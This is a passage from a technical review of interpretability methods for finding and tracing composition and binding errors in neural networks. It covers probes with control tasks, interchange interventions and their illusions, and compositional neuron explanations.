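Each column of Z is a weighted group of neurons, with all but the largest weights set to zero. Each entry of Y is a non-negative number giving the strength of one group at one word, so Y also shows which words a group responds to.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the groups detected concepts about as well as public sparse autoencoders and were better at steering in every layer tested. To test steering, the researchers amplified one group at a time while a model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The groups also often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples.

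The groups for the days of the week provide the best evidence about composition. In GPT-2 Large, all seven groups shared a core of neurons, and each had others of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names, by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised the score for that day, by between 0.5 (Tuesday) and 4.5 (Thursday), and lowered the scores for the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The model therefore seems to build "Thursday" from a part shared by all the days and a part specific to Thursday.

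Shafran and colleagues conclude that when a large dictionary splits a general feature into specific ones, this can reflect how the network combines neurons and need not be a by-product of training the autoencoder. That is plausible for weekdays, because they intervened on the neurons themselves, but Leask and colleagues' Einstein entry may have a different explanation. Shafran and colleagues also tested fewer than 500 groups at a time, and it is unclear whether their method works with many thousands.

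### Adding interactions between entries

An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot represent an effect that depends on two entries together. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) adds a component for such effects. It takes the strengths of the active entries and contributes a linear correction, plus a nonlinear one based on the products of pairs of strengths. For example, a product could capture an effect that "surprise" and "diagnosis" have together but neither has alone.

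Training the autoencoder and the new component together on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B cut the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. When Claflin replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the distortion of its predictions fell by about half. Nearly all of this improvement came from the linear part, which reduced the distortion by 50.9% on its own, compared with 8.6% for the products and 51.9% for both together.

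The large improvement is therefore weak evidence that networks encode interactions. In the published formula, the linear part adds a fixed vector for each active entry, scaled by the entry's strength, which an ordinary autoencoder could do by changing the entry's direction. The contribution from the products is more relevant to whether networks encode interactions. Claflin also found an entry in the new component whose effect on word choice depended on the combination of formality and emotion, but the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.027) and came from one layer of one model.

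Other recent designs address hierarchies like the one between "starts with S" and "short". *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes one in which the encoder chooses entries one at a time, each time working on what the earlier entries left unexplained. On artificial data, this captured hierarchical structure that ordinary autoencoders missed. Another design learns the links between general and specific features along with the features themselves, producing a set of trees instead of a flat list. Such links could make absorption easier to spot, because a reader would know that "starts with S" should appear whenever "short" does.

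### Knowledge without an entry

Even a perfect dictionary might not completely describe a network. It is hard to decide what counts as a simple feature. "Dog" seems simple, but it can be divided into breeds such as "greyhound", and there may be no correct level at which to stop. An entry's role can also depend on the rest of the computation. For example, a network that repeats an internal step might have a direction that represents the number of repetitions. That number would strongly affect the result, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate the direction might see no pattern.

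A network can also follow a rule without storing the rule as a feature. Suppose a chess program ranks one move above another because a long search found that it led to better outcomes. The program stores the final ranking, but the reason for it is spread over the entire search, and no single component represents it. Similarly, a language model might usually identify who chased whom through the joint effect of many weights, without any direction for the rule it follows. If the model then reversed the dog and the cat, a dictionary could list "dog", "cat" and "chase" correctly but have no entry for the step that went wrong.

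A feature dictionary can help researchers study how a network combines features, but it may not be a full inventory. If an entry fires for "red circle", researchers can intervene on it to test whether it affects the network's answer. If no such entry fires, the network may still have paired red with the circle in a form that the dictionary does not list.

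## How can an error in the whole be found and traced to the model?

A feature dictionary can't settle whether a network paired red with the circle. The network's answers can mislead, since it may answer correctly despite a wrong pairing or incorrectly despite a right one.

### Right answers and sound representations

Vegner and colleagues separate systematic behaviour (answering correctly about new combinations) from systematic representations (building those combinations from reusable parts). Correct answers are good evidence of systematic representations only if the task has no easier solution, which is hard to guarantee. In psychology, some animals passed a test of "same" and "different" by responding only to how varied the items were. A transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn very well, but its predictions implied roads that do not exist. When researchers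 forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. In the COGS benchmark, networks translate sentences into logical formulas. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols and made other changes that preserved the meanings, the same models did much better on unfamiliar sentence structures, so some of the earlier errors had come from the format. In another experiment, the variables needed for a new kind of problem could be decoded from a transformer's activations, but the transformer did not use them and failed to solve the problem.

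*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes how a system could represent colour and shape separately and still call a blue circle red because it gives red a higher prior probability. Suppose the prior is 95% for red and 5% for blue, and the image is 10 times as likely if the circle is blue. The probability of blue is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, so the system answers "red". The system's design is compositional, and the error comes from misreading the colour.

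### A search in six steps

Researchers therefore have to look inside the network. Each method for doing this can go wrong in its own ways, so the steps below combine several methods.

| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Check that the model detects the parts in the same images | Counting a misread colour as a binding error |
| 2. Train a probe for the pairing and test it on pairings left out of its training | Confusing what the probe memorised with what the model represents |
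| 3. Compare the probe's errors with those that misread parts would cause | Expecting the whole to be right more often than its parts allow |
| 4. Copy the suspected representation from one image to another | Blaming a representation that the model does not use |
| 5. Check that the right answers change, and only those | Taking general damage for a change of pairing |
| 6. Repeat on natural images | Assuming that photographs work like simple drawings |

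Suppose a vision-language model sees 1,000 drawings, each containing two shapes of different colours, and has to name the colour of one shape in each. (If there were too many drawings to test, ranking them by how much the objects' vectors overlap could suggest where to start.) The model gets 200 wrong. When the researchers ask separately which colours and which shapes each of those 200 drawings contains, the model makes a mistake in 60, leaving 140 errors to explain.

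The researchers then train a probe to read the pairing from the model's activation vectors, much as propositional probes do for text. To test it on a red square and a blue circle, they leave out every training drawing that pairs red or blue with a square or a circle. If they left out only blue circles, the probe would be trained on red circles and might be biased toward that pairing, which could look like a binding error in the model. Suppose the probe reads the wrong pairing in 90 of the 140 drawings and the right one in 50.

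Probes for the individual colours and shapes are each right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four parts are read correctly in 0.98⁴ = 92% of drawings, so misread parts should affect only about 11 of the 140 drawings and can't explain most of the 90 wrong readings.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Linear probes missed almost all the pairing information in DINOv2's summary token, so finding it may require a more flexible probe. But a flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk.

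Hewitt and Liang's main example was labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activation vectors from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

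| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the control task shows that the large one could have done nearly as well by memorising words. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

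A low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74% on the control task. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. If the activation vectors make each word easy to identify, they also help with the control task.

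Researchers still use control tasks, and newer ones test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written reasoning would help when patched in. Vectors from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes reported in the main text did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

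The researchers can apply the same idea to the coloured shapes by shuffling the pairing labels among drawings that contain the same two colours and the same two shapes. A probe that relies only on the features and on which pairings are common will then do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

### Swapping representations

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether it does with interchange interventions. The researchers run a network on one input, replace the activation vector at a chosen place with the one another input produces there, and compare the output with a prediction.

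The prediction comes from a causal model, a simple account of the steps the network might take. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two at a place L and then adds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If researchers replace the vector at L with the vector the network produces there for (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every step, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a step in the causal model has the same effect as changing the matching place in the network.

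Trained networks rarely match a causal model perfectly. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judged the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". It was 88% accurate, compared with 46% for a simpler recurrent network. For each network, they took 1,000 examples it had judged correctly, tried the swap on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group in which every swap gave the predicted output. For most steps of the causal model, BERT had sizeable groups, much larger than those of the recurrent network.

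Probes could decode the logical relation between the two object phrases at nearly every place tested, and selectivity made little difference, but swaps worked at only a few places. A researcher who relied on probes could therefore have looked for the cause of an error in many places that BERT does not use.

Geiger and colleagues used only correct judgements, so their results explain BERT's successes. Tracing an error requires swapping vectors between a case the model gets wrong and one it gets right. In the invented example, the researchers match each of the 140 failed drawings with one that the model gets right. The two drawings show the same objects in the same places, but at slightly different sizes. The researchers copy the suspected vector from the successful drawing to the failed one. Suppose this corrects 72 of the 90 answers where the probe read the wrong pairing, but only 4 of the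 50 where it read the right one.

This pattern suggests that most of the 72 errors came from a false record of the pairing. If the record had been missing, the probe would have done no better than chance, and copying in a good record should have helped about equally in both groups. The 46 uncorrected errors in the other group probably arose elsewhere, perhaps because later layers did not use a correct record. Copying in the other direction is a further check, since a false record should make the model fail on the matching drawing.

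The researchers should also ask the model about the other shape. If the model had recorded red with the circle and blue with the square, a successful swap should correct both answers. The model should still report the same colours and shapes, since Harding's caution about side effects also applies to swaps.

A single vector also encodes size, position and much else, so the researchers may want to swap only the part that encodes the pairing. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes interchange interventions on variables that are spread across many units. In distributed alignment search, a common method, researchers use training to find which directions to swap, so that the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction. This makes the swaps more precise, but the training can produce the effect it was meant to detect.

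### Effects created by the swap

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit does not affect the output, and the second is always 0. Suppose the network runs on 3, and we replace the hidden vector's component along the direction halfway between the first two units with the component from a run on 5. The hidden vector changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This direction appears to carry the input, but the network normally uses the third unit.

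The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a text says that Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a bottle of milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name.

| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All the hidden neurons of one layer | −8% |
| One learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% |
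| The same direction, without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% |
| One learned direction in the vector passed between layers | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers cannot read | 127.5% |

The unreadable part cannot affect the answer by itself, so if the model uses the direction, removing that part should barely reduce the swap's effect. Most of the effect disappeared for the neurons but remained for the vector passed between layers, and further tests supported the view that the model uses the direction in that vector. Other researchers dispute whether the neuron result is an illusion, since the swap may reveal a route that exists in the network. Even if it does, the swap is poor evidence about how the network normally computes its answer.

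Another warning sign is that swapping a learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a vector approximately add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a learned direction moved the model's judgement of a film review about three times as far as swapping the whole vector. The rest of the vector must therefore have moved the judgement in the opposite direction, about twice as far as the full swap did.

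The excess came largely from training the direction to make the effect as large as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of a whole swap instead, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend measuring the whole swap at the same place, reporting the ratio between the two effects, and not concluding that a model uses a place where only the learned swap works. If copying whole vectors in the invented example corrected 5 answers and a learned direction corrected 72, the 72 would reflect the training more than the model's record of the pairing.

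Swaps can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hidden unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The unit outputs 0 for every natural vector in classes A and B. One B vector is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network now answers "A", as the researchers intended, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

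Grant and colleagues repeated Feng and Steinhardt's experiments on binding tags and found that activations left their natural range. The same happened with sparse autoencoders and learned directions. They do not conclude that the earlier findings were wrong, because some of these shifts have no effect on later layers. They propose training the swap to stay close to natural vectors that have the intended properties. In a small artificial network, this reduced the measured shift from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. A smaller shift lowers the risk that the swap works through a route the model does not normally use, but does not rule it out.

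*reward-lens* (2026) automates a similar check by flagging vectors that lie unusually far from the average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. The cutoff has to account for the number of dimensions, d, because ordinary vectors typically lie about √d from the average on this measure. Copying whole vectors between closely matched drawings is a simpler precaution, because the model itself produced the copied vector, though it may not fit with the vectors at other positions.

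These safeguards do not help if researchers have too much freedom in how they match a network to a causal model. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a 2025 result that causal abstraction becomes vacuous without limits on the transformation that links the network to the causal model. A complicated enough transformation can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

### Finding suspects in photographs

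The last step is to repeat the tests on natural images. Results from drawings do not always carry over, as Savietto and colleagues found when they tried to steer shapes in photographs. Matched pairs of natural images are also hard to find, and researchers may not know which combination of features to suspect. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced an early method that helps researchers find combinations to test by describing each neuron with a logical formula.

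One study examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, it marked the 0.5% of pixels, across all images, where the neuron was most active. It then compared these pixels with those that people had labelled with each of 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "blue". It scored the overlap by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

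Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels, "water" covers 150, and 60 are in both. The score is 60 / 190 = 0.32. If excluding blue water leaves 80 pixels, and the neuron fires on 55 of them, "water AND NOT blue" scores 55 / 125 = 0.44, so it describes the neuron better.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas scored the single concepts, kept the best ten, extended each with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, and kept the best ten again. They repeated this until the formulas contained ten concepts. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099. One neuron whose best single match was "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. In a sample of 128 neurons, Mu and Andreas judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

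The formulas also predicted errors. A neuron for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the network's answer to "grotto". Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to igloos, so pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". Unlike the igloo, the blue water also misled several other networks, which suggests a bias in their shared training data.

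The method worked on sentences too. One neuron in a network that compared sentences responded to "nobody" and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly report a contradiction with "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen".

Such edits are good tests because the formula predicts the error before anyone sees it. But an average score of 0.099 leaves most of a neuron's activity unexplained, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as causal proof. The kind of input also limits what the formulas can express. In an image, "red AND square" picks out pixels that are both red and part of a square, so it records a pairing, but image formulas cannot express relations such as "above". In a sentence, the concepts only indicate which words are present, so no formula can distinguish "John loves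 Mary" from "Mary loves John".

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) improves the search by calculating the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discarding the partial formula if another formula is already certain to score higher. This finds the best formula of up to three concepts within the rules of the search. The older search had missed it for 9% of the neurons in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. However, where the two searches disagreed in ResNet, the average score rose only from 0.073 to 0.077.

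Some disagreements between formulas cannot be settled with the existing images. For one neuron, the older search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has exactly the same score, because no image in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room. The two formulas predict different responses to such an image, so a new picture of that combination is needed to show which is right. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends the method beyond a fixed list of concepts, but adding concepts does not add images of the missing combinations.

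### Removing one subtask at a time

A formula describes one neuron, but a network may spread a step of its computation over many weights. Lepori and colleagues looked for groups of weights that carry out separate subtasks. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In one version, three images showed one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule.

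A network could detect "inside and touching" as a single combination, or it could check "inside" and "touching" separately. To find out which, the researchers froze the trained weights and learned a mask that kept the smallest subnetwork they could find that still detected "inside". They then tested that subnetwork alone and the original network without the subnetwork's weights.

| What the researchers test | If the subtasks are separate | If the network learned only the combination |
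|---|---|---|
| The "inside" subnetwork alone | Better at "inside" than at "touching" | Equally good at both |
| The network without those weights | Worse at "inside" than at "touching" | Equally bad at both |

The removal test matters because training a mask is a kind of learning, and could assemble an "inside" detector that the original network never used. Many results fitted the prediction for separate subtasks, both in image networks and in a small version of BERT trained on grammatical agreement, but others were mixed. In a ResNet50 trained on "touching" and the number of shapes, the researchers found a separate subnetwork for "touching", but number seemed to depend on weights spread more widely. Three of the results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in BERT but not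 in the image networks.

The method requires researchers to name the subtasks in advance. The subtasks used here, "inside" and "touching", could not reveal binding errors because both describe the same two shapes. Researchers could adapt the method to coloured shapes by looking for weights that pair colours with shapes. If they removed those weights, the model should still be able to list red, blue, square and circle, but have to guess which colour belongs to the circle.
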